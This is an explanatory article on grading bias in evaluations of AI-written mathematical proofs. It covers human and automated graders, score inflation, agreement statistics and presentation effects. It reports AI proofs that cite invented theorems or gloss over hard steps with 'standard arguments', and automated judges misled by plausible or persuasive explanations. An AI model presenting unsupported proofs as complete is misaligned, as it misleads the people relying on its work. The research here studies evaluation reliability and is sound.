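# Grading bias in evaluations of AI mathematical proofs

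## How is a mathematical proof graded, and what does it mean for a grade to be biased?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from assumptions and results that mathematicians already accept. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and developers and academics compare these systems by how many of their proofs are correct. The grader is usually a mathematician, but it can also be an automated grader, which is a second language model instructed to mark the first one's proofs. Grading bias is a systematic difference between the marks a grader gives and the marks the proofs deserve. It can make a system's reported score too low or too high, and the second case is called score inflation.

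### Why a proof needs a judge

Grading a numerical answer is nearly mechanical. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) collected 400 olympiad problems with short answers and used a language model to compare each system's final answer with the known one. The model's grade matched the human grade on 791 of 800 answers. The main difficulty was recognising when two differently written expressions are equal.

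Proofs often can't be graded by comparing final answers, because many problems already state the conclusion ("Prove that ...") and every submission ends with it. When a problem does ask for an answer, a bad argument can still reach the correct one. One of the problems that Luong and colleagues set asks for all strictly increasing functions g, taking every real value, with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found that g(x) = 5x works, and concluded, correctly, that it was the unique solution. But the model had ruled out only other functions of that form, and at an olympiad the proof would earn little or no credit.

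So the judge has to read the argument and check whether each step follows. Some steps are false. In another proof that Luong and colleagues examined, the model inferred that B ≥ C from the facts that A ≥ B and A ≥ C. The mistake is obvious in this form, but it is easy to overlook when B is a fourth root and C is a product of four variables. Their automated proof grader often missed errors of this sort.

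Missing steps are harder to catch than false ones, because the judge has to notice an absence. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) documents such gaps in the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. About 30 expert referees assessed 39 AI solutions to ten problems. They repeatedly complained that the solutions handled routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult steps, sometimes just appealing to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that do not contain the result in question.

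Wrong citations are common enough to need a separate check. *QED* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing proofs, reports that without a dedicated citation checker, a high percentage of the references in research-level proofs by strong models contained errors, from misattributed results to invented theorems. Such a proof can be valid from line to line and still depend on a lemma (an auxiliary result) that nobody has proved. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) adds two other faults, which are introducing a premise without justification and replacing the problem with a different one without saying so. All eight proofs audited there failed because of an unjustified premise, though eight is a small sample.

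A judge who finds a fault must decide how much it matters. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced proofs, separates fatal errors from recoverable ones. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, as when a proof shows only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. A recoverable error, such as a slip of notation or a small omitted justification, needs only a local repair. Annotators don't have to record anything after the first fatal error, since the proof has already failed. Many real faults are close to the line between fatal and recoverable, so the verdict on them depends on who is judging.

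### The scales

The simplest scale has two values, correct and incorrect. It suits a headline figure such as "40% of problems solved", but it has no grade for a proof that is nearly right. Luong and colleagues describe a largely correct solution whose key lemma was false as written because the model had left out a condition. Once the condition is added, the lemma follows immediately. A human grader gave the solution six points out of seven, but the automated grader marked it as wrong.

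Those seven points are the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, where each of six problems is scored from 0 to 7. A rubric, which olympiads call a marking scheme, lists what earns or loses points. The IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential, but *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one of its own for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial. It gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients vanish, and two for a lemma that finishes the proof. It caps the total at five if the lemma is flawed and deducts a point for minor gaps.

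Most olympiad solutions score near the ends of the scale, at 0 to 2 or 5 to 7. Luong and colleagues still prefer the scale to a plain pass or fail because they consider grading prose partly subjective. Two competent graders can disagree about whether a claim has enough justification, and on a longer scale that disagreement changes the score by about a point instead of reversing the verdict. This advantage shrinks when an evaluator converts the points into a share of problems solved, because that requires a pass mark, the minimum score at which a proof counts as correct.

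Research mathematics has no marking schemes, so First Proof borrowed the categories of a journal referee. A solution could be essentially flawless, need minor revisions, need major revisions, or deserve rejection because its strategy was not clearly salvageable. The first two counted as a pass. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to call revisions minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix the error that they would not need to review the correction. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could fall no lower than minor revisions, however bad its exposition, meaning the clarity of its writing. Referees therefore could not fail such a solution for poor writing alone. A similar rule could not stop them from passing a wrong proof because it was well written, since that happens only when they miss the error.

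### What formal verification settles

Formal verification checks proofs without a judge of this kind. An author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Polished wording has no effect on whether the kernel accepts the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, pointed out when OpenAI announced ten results with Lean certificates. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. Even after people had translated and reviewed all 50 statements, an audit by AI models found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers.

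Ma and colleagues graded prose anyway because most mathematics, in teaching and in research, is written in it, and because automatic translation into a formal language was brittle. The first reason still holds, but the second has weakened a good deal since 2025. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted formal proofs for 40 of those 50 *Annals* theorems. Translation can also change the proof being checked. If a translator, human or machine, fills a gap while putting the proof into Lean, the kernel checks the repaired version, and the prose that the system submitted may still deserve only three points out of seven.

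### Bias and random error

Where people or models do grade prose, it helps to think of a mark as a sum:

**mark = deserved mark + grader's leniency + effect of presentation + noise**

The deserved mark is what a proof earns under the rubric for the mathematics on the page. Leniency is the amount a particular grader adds to every proof's mark, and it is negative for a harsh grader. The effect of presentation is the marks a proof gains or loses through tone, layout or fluency. If the rubric awards points for clarity, those points are part of the deserved mark and are not bias. Noise is the remainder, which changes from one reading to the next and averages zero.

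Proof grading is noisy even among experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and compared the marks of two human experts. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time. Their average marks differed by only 0.08 points, so neither was noticeably more lenient than the other.

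Grading a proof several times and averaging the marks reduces noise but doesn't change the other error terms. Ma and colleagues ran the same automated grader five times on each proof. Averaging the five marks cut the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, from 1.265 points to 1.169. The average signed error stayed at 0.018. This grader had hardly any bias to begin with, but one that added two points to every proof would still add two points however many times it ran. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) similarly found that repetition made automated graders' scores for student essays stable but not more accurate.

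The two bias terms affect rankings differently. On a points scale, a grader who is equally lenient to every system raises all their scores equally, which leaves their order unchanged. With a pass mark, the same leniency can change the order, because the system with the most proofs just below the mark gains the most. Presentation bias favours whichever system writes more persuasively, so it can also change the order.

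Researchers in educational testing use a more formal version of the sum, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of text summaries by people and models. In that paper, the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the next higher category instead of the current one equals the summary's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, minus a threshold for that category. The Rasch model estimates quality from the ratings and has no term for presentation, so if every rater likes a confident style, it estimates a higher quality for confident texts.

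The same problem affects every measure of bias, because nobody can directly observe the mark a proof deserves. Studies instead use a human reference score, given by one expert or by several after discussion, and measure how far the grader departs from it. If good prose also sways the experts, this comparison does not show the bias they share with the grader.

### Measuring bias and agreement

The most direct measure of grading bias is the mean signed error, which is the average of the grader's mark minus the reference mark across all proofs. A positive value means the grader overmarks on average. Ospanov and colleagues gave several automated graders the same 48 solutions and instructions. With solutions marked out of seven, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a mean error of −0.62 points and Kimi-K2.5 had one of +2.15.

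A mean signed error near zero is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Ma and colleagues tested an o3 grader that was given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its mean signed error was −0.008, but its marks were off by almost a full point on average. It overmarked proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.31 points and undermarked o3's own by 0.37, which shifts a comparison between those two systems by about two thirds of a point in Gemini's favor.

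The key measure for pass-or-fail grading is the false pass rate, the share of incorrect proofs that a grader accepts as correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, built on the Nemotron models, that entered the 2026 IMO. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Two model-based evaluations had agreed with the officials on the four correct proofs, but both had also given credit for the two incorrect ones. Six proofs are too few to estimate a rate, but reporting only that the evaluations were right on four out of six would hide the fact that they accepted both incorrect proofs.

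Now take 100 proofs, of which 40 are correct. A grader passes 95% of the correct ones, which makes 38, and 20% of the 60 incorrect ones, which makes 12. The reported score is 50%, ten points too high. The general rule, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out for any grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, is:

**reported score = share correct × pass rate on correct proofs + share incorrect × false pass rate**

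As Lee and colleagues point out, the direction of the bias depends on how good the system is. A system that produces fewer correct proofs gives the grader more chances to pass an incorrect one. With the error rates above, the grader inflates every score below 80% and deflates every score above it. For example, a system with 90% of its proofs correct would get 87.5%. A grader with fixed error rates can therefore overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones, which narrows the measured gap between them.

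How well does this grader agree with the truth? It is right about 38 correct proofs and 48 incorrect ones, so raw agreement is 86%. Some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side says "correct". Here the grader passes half of all proofs, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and κ is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. If only five proofs in 100 were correct, a grader that failed everything would agree with the truth 95% of the time and have a kappa of zero. The statistic can also mislead the other way. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, an automated judge scored slightly below zero on rare kinds of violation despite high raw agreement, because a handful of disagreements outweighed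 everything else. For marks from 0 to 7 researchers use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size, so that a gap of seven points weighs 49 times as much as a gap of one. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues reached 0.76 on that measure.

None of these agreement figures shows whether a grader's errors raise or lower the score. The grader above passed 12 incorrect proofs and failed two correct ones, giving a reported score of 50%. If it had instead passed two incorrect proofs and failed 12 correct ones, raw agreement would still be 86% and kappa would be almost the same, at 0.70, but the reported score would be 30%.

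Correlation has a similar limitation, since adding two points to every mark leaves it unchanged. Luong and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between the average marks that their automated proof grader and human experts gave to 14 models. They still list a general tendency to overestimate scores among the grader's faults. Sunkavalli tested twelve models as graders of Portuguese exam essays. Their marks correlated about equally with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

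### When one system is more persuasive

Suppose a second system also gets 40 proofs out of 100 right, but its wrong proofs are more convincing, and the same grader's false pass rate on them rises to 40%.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 40 | 40 |
| Correct proofs passed | 38 | 38 |
| Incorrect proofs passed | 12 | 24 |
| Reported score | 50% | 62% |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 86% | 74% |
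| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The second system leads by 12 points, entirely because of presentation. A larger test would not help, because with 10,000 proofs the expected gap would still be 12 points and would only look more certain. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the general condition, in which a judge may score the outputs of two systems differently even though the difference in their quality has not changed.

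How often this happens with proofs has to be measured, but it does happen with simpler material. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had automated judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. For each model, Fiedler subtracted the judge's pass rate on wrong answers from its pass rate on correct ones. The difference is zero for a judge that cannot tell right from wrong. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Evaluators can correct a score for known grader error, but Fiedler found that a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could rank the weaker one higher with high statistical confidence.

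## Does the way a proof is written change its mark?

In the two-system example, one system's wrong proofs were more convincing than the other's. The way the proofs are written could cause such a difference. A grader may take fluent prose as a sign that the writer understands the subject, or length as a sign of thoroughness. A confident phrase such as "it is easy to see" can lead a grader to overlook a missing step. Graders may also accept a proof more quickly if it has numbered lemmas and typeset formulas, because it looks like correct proofs they have read before. Conversely, a correct proof in terse or odd prose may get a lower mark than its mathematics deserves.

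The experiments below all concern automated graders, and few used full proofs. The evidence on human graders comes mostly from experts' comments on the proofs they marked, and nobody had deliberately varied the style of those proofs.

### Fluent explanations and confident phrases

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested the effect of fluency on questions that involve images. Fourteen automated graders judged proposed answers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an explanation. A plausible explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that they rejected by about 13 percentage points. Other explanations were empty, adding text but no support for the answer. When graders had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation and only 10% of the time with an empty one. So most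 of the effect came from the explanation's content rather than the extra text.

Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones (12.5 points against 12.7). This matters for proofs because a wrong proof is always a wrong claim with an explanation attached, and it can mislead a grader even if its author isn't trying to. The effect averaged about 20 points for open-source graders and 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones, but the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording raised the marks that automated graders gave to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, by up to 4.2% for the most resistant of the 14 models tested.

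A sophisticated but incorrect framework can also mislead an automated grader of olympiad proofs. Ma and colleagues found this to be a recurring cause of error when they read 50 solutions on which their grader had repeatedly missed the expert mark by two points or more. In one case, Gemini had built an elaborate argument around a height function without checking that certain paths don't cross, which the proof requires. But the grader was not lenient overall. It gave more than a point too much to 10.8% of solutions and more than a point too little to 12.2%.

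Experts often spot flaws in confidently written proofs. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts mark more than 1,300 AI proofs of university-level problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts penalised broken logic and missing assumptions in proofs that often got partial credit from automated graders for persuasive structure. They routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof cited an advanced theorem instead of working through its central derivation. First Proof's referees complained of similar shortcuts. Such comments can't show how many gaps confident phrasing hid, because referees can only complain about the gaps they notice.

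### Length

Longer answers tend to score higher, but that alone is not evidence of bias, since complete answers usually need more words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of completeness. Six automated graders used a rubric to mark six sets of short written answers. For answers to the same question, the correlation between length and mark was typically 0.60 to 0.74. Yet the three sets by one model averaged 0.875 at about 230 characters per answer, while the three by a wordier model averaged 0.868 at about 520. One of the short sets outscored one of the long ones by 0.055.

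Longer answers to the same question probably scored higher because they covered more of the rubric. The wordier model used more characters to cover about the same amount, and the graders gave it no extra marks. This is fairly good evidence against a simple length bonus in automated graders that have a rubric. It is weaker evidence about research proofs, which had a limit of 12 pages in First Proof. The concern with those is that graders could more easily miss an error in a long proof, and answers of a few sentences can't test that.

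### Layout and other surface cues

Gonzalez and colleagues state that automated graders rely heavily on style. In one study they cite, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues showed automated graders two solutions to a problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the grader's verdict from either the solutions' vocabulary or just their sequences of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The classifiers were right about 70–75% of the time, compared with 50–55% for always guessing the most common verdict, "both correct".

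The graders also favoured the stronger model when it was wrong. Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct solution in 94.6% of 1,655 cases in which Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong. On an easier set of problems, Gemma was right and Qwen wrong in 20 cases, and Llama identified the correct solution in only 15% of them. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models word their solutions more convincingly and that this misleads the grader.

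That may be right, but their results have other explanations. Strong models write in a recognisable way and are usually correct, so style would partly predict a grader's verdicts even if the grader checked every step. The grader may also get the same problems wrong as a strong model, and accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. The study used problems with final answers, and nobody rewrote a solution to see whether the verdict changed.

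Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, used surface cues to predict the grades in a public test set of 292 proofs. They wrote a rule that calls a proof correct if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle, and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because AI models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A classifier built on a small model's numerical summary of each text was right 75% of the time. These results show that a grader could do well on the test by following surface cues, but not that any grader does.

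A second experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues comes closer to that question. They trained a grader to match human verdicts on proofs, then tested it on a different collection of competition proofs. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On problems with a checkable final answer, this share barely changed (60% before, 63% after), but the share of correct solutions that the grader accepted fell from 67% to 17%. It had become far stricter without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues think it had learned to spot the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics. However, some of the new rejections may have been deserved, because a missing justification is a real fault in a proof and a solution with the right answer can still have one.

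*QEDBENCH* has the best measurement of the effect of layout. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the marks each AI grader gave with how densely the proofs used LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, but GPT-5.2 Pro's marks did not rise with LaTeX density. Qwen and Llama probably gave some credit for the look of a proof, because if formula-heavy proofs were better, GPT-5.2 Pro should have favoured them too. Its marks were the closest to the experts' in most subjects. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in marks.

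### The restyling experiment

To separate the effect of style from that of quality, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the style of answers without changing their content. They used 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. For each question, they wrote a good answer in standard academic English and then three restyled versions: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language, and one imitating the phrasing of a non-native speaker. This gave 180 restyled answers.

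Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all 240 answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Their prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows the average number of points lost with each kind of restyling. The paper lists ten of the 18 results, and limits for the other eight can be calculated from each model's overall average.

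| Subject and restyling | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays, non-native | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays, grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, informal | 0.35 | at most 0.20 either way |
| Mathematics, non-native | at most 0.05 either way | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, grammar errors | 0.00 | at most 0.20 either way |
| Programming, informal | at most 0.05 either way | at most 0.20 either way |
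| Programming, non-native | at most 0.05 either way | 0.15 |
| Programming, grammar errors | at most 0.05 either way | at most 0.20 either way |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant, so the instruction to ignore style did not work for essays. Some of the loss may have been deserved, because turning an argument into slang can make it less precise, and the same team wrote and rated all the answers. But a drop of almost two points for informality is hard to explain that way.

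Outside essays, the only significant result was Qwen's penalty of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in mathematics (p = 0.017). This result needs repeating, because twelve of the tests concerned mathematics or programming, and even if style had no effect on any of them, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold by luck. Llama's penalty of 0.35 for informal mathematics was not significant. It amounts to seven points over 20 answers, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a few answers probably lost several points each while most lost none.

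These results may not extend to proofs, because the mathematics items were short exercises in algebra, geometry, statistics and arithmetic. In one of them, the informal version subtracts 5 from both sides to get 2x = 8, then concludes "boom x = 4". A grader can confirm that without paying attention to the prose. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, and their marks had almost no correlation with the human ones, which varied between 7 and 10. With the models' marks so close to the maximum, small effects of style would be hard to see.

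The items show that two graders could usually recognise a short, correct calculation written in slang or broken English. They can't show whether polished writing helps a wrong proof pass, because all the base answers were sound. They also can't show what happens in an argument of several pages, where the reasoning is written in sentences and the grader has to decide whether each claim has enough support. Jadhav and colleagues propose that the bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. By that reasoning, long proofs would show more bias than the algebra and less than the essays, but nobody has run the same experiment on long proofs.

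### Unpolished work by real students

If odd prose lowers marks, tidying it should bring an automated grader's marks closer to the experts'. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on real exam answers in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 answers by high-school students and 224 that AI models had written in the role of a student. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 28.7% of the real answers and 12.8% of the imitations. Three other graders also did worse on the real answers.

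Mao and colleagues then took 72 student answers that the grader had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the logic. The grader still misjudged 64 of them by at least two points. The eight improvements may overstate the effect of style, because a grader's marks vary between readings, and answers chosen for their large errors tend to be marked more accurately the second time even if left unchanged. This suggests that the graders' main difficulty was with the students' reasoning rather than its presentation.

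The test used students' handwritten work that software had already transcribed and translated into English, which may have removed some of its oddness. Mao and colleagues also selected only large errors, so they could not detect a style penalty of half a point. In a separate analysis of 64 large errors, they attributed 18 to unusual formatting or skipped steps that had confused the grader. In most of the other 46, the grader was too generous, giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooking a gap.

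### Human graders

Handwriting and neatness can't lead human markers to favour one AI system over another, because AI proofs arrive typed. They could matter when a contest compares AI systems with students. In 2025, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues submitted a typeset AI entry to the Miklós Schweitzer competition for university students (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). It did not stand out for being typed, because people also submit their solutions there as PDFs.

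AI systems still differ in how they write proofs, and human graders notice. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad by hand. They found GPT-5.4's proofs clear, precise and easier to follow than the others. Qwen3.5-397B's proofs were often too short and left out important details, and GLM 5 tended to write long paragraphs that were hard to follow. The reviewers treated these as comments on writing quality, separate from correctness.

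GPT-5.4 also scored 95%, well above most of the other models. Perhaps a model that reasons well also writes well, or perhaps graders gave it the benefit of the doubt on a few points because its writing was clear. Comments and scores from a single round of marking can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving two groups of experts the same proofs in different styles, including some proofs with errors. How much presentation affects experts' marks for AI proofs is unknown, and the figures for the automated graders above shouldn't be used as an estimate.

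### Giving credit for clarity and being misled by it

Marks that a rubric sets aside for clarity are not bias, since a proof is meant to convince a reader. On the scale that Gonzalez and colleagues used, a proof with only expository oversights gets 0.9 instead of 1, which still meets the pass mark of 0.9. First Proof asked its referees to give most weight to correctness and to comment on exposition as well. In both cases a reader can tell how the writing affected the assessment.

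The way a proof is written may affect a mark for exposition, but it should not affect a mark for correctness. In principle, one can test for this bias by rewriting the proof without changing its mathematics and marking it again.

Missing steps make this test harder to apply. Suppose a proof says that a series "clearly converges". Changing this to "one readily sees that it converges" only changes the style, so it should not raise the mark. Changing it to "it converges by comparison with the sum of 1/n²" adds a reason, and a higher mark for correctness may be fair. How much a writer can leave out also depends on the reader. In complex analysis, the experts in *QEDBENCH* accepted unstated steps in standard calculations, but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks that averaged 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts' marks, apparently because they required every step to be written out. This is the clearest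 case of automated graders penalising terse proofs, although it is partly a disagreement about what the proofs deserved.

Clear writing can also lower a mark for good reason, because errors are easier to find in a well-organised proof. When a proof is obscure, the grader must either give it the benefit of the doubt or refuse credit for the parts they can't follow. Refusing credit is defensible, because the writer is responsible for making the argument checkable. But the proof may still be correct, so it would be misleading to count it among the system's mathematical errors.

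Making the style of proofs uniform before grading can reduce its influence on marks. Dekoninck and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every olympiad solution in the same formal style, with correct LaTeX and no obvious repetition, before the automated graders marked it. The model may fill a gap in a proof as it rewrites, as can happen in translation into Lean. The researchers checked by hand that the model followed its instructions, which included preserving the mathematics. Marking both the original and the rewritten version of each proof would also measure how much style affected the mark.

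## Does the mark depend on how expert the grader is?

Rewriting every proof in the same style doesn't remove differences between graders, who range from former olympiad contestants to specialists in the exact topic of a research problem. A more expert grader may find more errors and so give lower marks, but can also see how to complete an argument that would stop a less experienced reader, which can raise the mark.

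### Who grades AI proofs

Most graders of olympiad problems are former contestants. They know the usual techniques and have a good sense of how much detail a contest jury expects. They also know the old problems, which helps them spot irrelevant citations. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited geometry problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, at points where it seemed to be stuck and often when the problem had nothing to do with geometry. A former contestant might see at once that the citation was irrelevant, while a professor of topology might have to look it up. The professor would have the advantage if the citation came from graduate-level topology.

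Doctoral students know more advanced mathematics than most contestants, but evaluations don't always separate them from mathematicians who already have a PhD. The 48 experts in *QEDBENCH*, for example, included both.

A mathematician from an adjacent field can follow most of a research proof but may not know which of its lemmas are standard. For example, if a proof calls an inequality "well known" but the inequality is false without an extra condition, a reader who has seen similar inequalities may accept it. *RMA* (2026), which presents an AI system for research mathematics, describes a way to reduce this risk. Mathematicians graded First Proof solutions within their own areas and could answer "inconclusive" if they could not establish a specialised claim with reasonable confidence.

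Specialists are more likely to recognise a false inequality. But they may know a step so well that they fill it in as they read, don't notice that it's missing from the proof, and give the AI system credit for it.

The author of a problem usually knows best where its difficulty lies, and research-level tests often depend on such authors. Professional mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed all 77 problems in *IMProofBench* (2025). If authors also grade the answers, they may use their own solution as the standard and mark down a valid proof that uses a different method.

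The evidence for this last risk comes from automated graders. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. They rejected the other three because the judge had compared several AI proofs with a longer reference proof and marked them down for leaving out a case that the statement didn't require. Luong and colleagues also found that their automated grader was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. Gonzalez and colleagues told their human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever approach it took. That is a sensible precaution, but it is unknown how often human graders need it.

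### What mathematicians accept as valid

Even research mathematicians can disagree about a short proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 of them to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus. According to *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, the argument derived the formula that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. The researchers told participants that it had been submitted to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal.

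The formula is true, but the argument swaps the order of a limit and an integral without justification. The swap works in this case but not in general. For example, the function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and zero elsewhere always has area 1 under it. As n grows, its value at any fixed point eventually becomes zero, so the limit has area 0.

Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 (27%) judged the argument valid and the other 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident in their judgement.

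The 29 might have overlooked the swap, so the researchers pointed it out and asked whether criticizing it was reasonable. More than 80% of each side said it was. But 24 of the 29, and 24% of those who had rejected the argument, said the swap was not enough to make the argument invalid. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what a proof may leave unsaid, and more careful reading would not have resolved it.

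Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In a seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) called the study valuable but replied that the data do not support such a strong conclusion. Caution is warranted because people who share a standard can still disagree about how much a particular journal's readers will know. The researchers also tested only one argument, which had a debatable gap, so the result can't show how often mathematicians disagree about proofs in general. In a later survey of five arguments, 94 mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the three typical proofs were valid.

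That consensus does not extend to every simple proof. Weber and colleagues combined two studies in which 20 mathematicians judged two elementary arguments about divisibility. Earlier researchers had chosen one because they considered it plainly valid and the other because it had a gap. Only 14 of the 20 accepted the valid argument, and only 12 rejected the one with the gap.

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes interviews with eight of those 20. All were active researchers, but none worked in number theory, the subject of the proofs, so they resembled graders from adjacent fields. The argument with the gap was a five-line proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. It went straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n".

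All eight saw that a standard theorem would fill the gap: if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Five still rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one couldn't decide without knowing what the student who supposedly wrote it had been taught. They needed a rule about what the writer could assume, not more knowledge of number theory. An AI system isn't taking a course, so whoever organises the grading has to supply that rule.

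Weber also recorded how the eight mathematicians dealt with individual statements in the proofs. On 225 occasions, one of them read a statement that needed checking.

| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after working out a short proof | 15 |
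| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Checking examples can give false reassurance. One mathematician checked only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. That statement is true, but the same check would also support the false statement that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 10 when divided by 16 for every even a, which fails at a = 4.

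Many referees also check examples. Weber and colleagues report a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers. Of these, 43% said that when they were unsure of a statement in a proof, they commonly tried one or more carefully chosen examples, became confident enough to assume the statement was correct, and read on. Another 28% disagreed. This habit may be riskier with AI proofs, if a model is more likely than a human author to state a lemma it has not proved.

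### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus, published in June 2025, is a large and well-documented set of AI proofs graded by people. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest from undergraduate contests. Thirteen judges divided the grading and marked each proof as correct or incorrect. All had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Only judges qualified to mark undergraduate problems received them.

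The judges saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They had to justify each verdict in writing. Before the main grading, four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs, and the team used their feedback to clarify the instructions.

Some of those instructions address the risks described above. A proof could cite a theorem only if a judge could find it immediately online, which made it harder for an invented or obscure lemma to pass as standard. If a proof called a step trivial when it was not, the judge had to assume the model didn't know how to derive it, rather than fill in the gap for the model.

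Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. This low rate shows that they were usually confident in their verdicts, but it doesn't measure how often they were right.

A better guide to their accuracy comes from the roughly 10% of proofs that two judges marked. The two agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues converted this into an error rate for a single judge, p, by assuming that the judges made mistakes independently. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

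**0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²**

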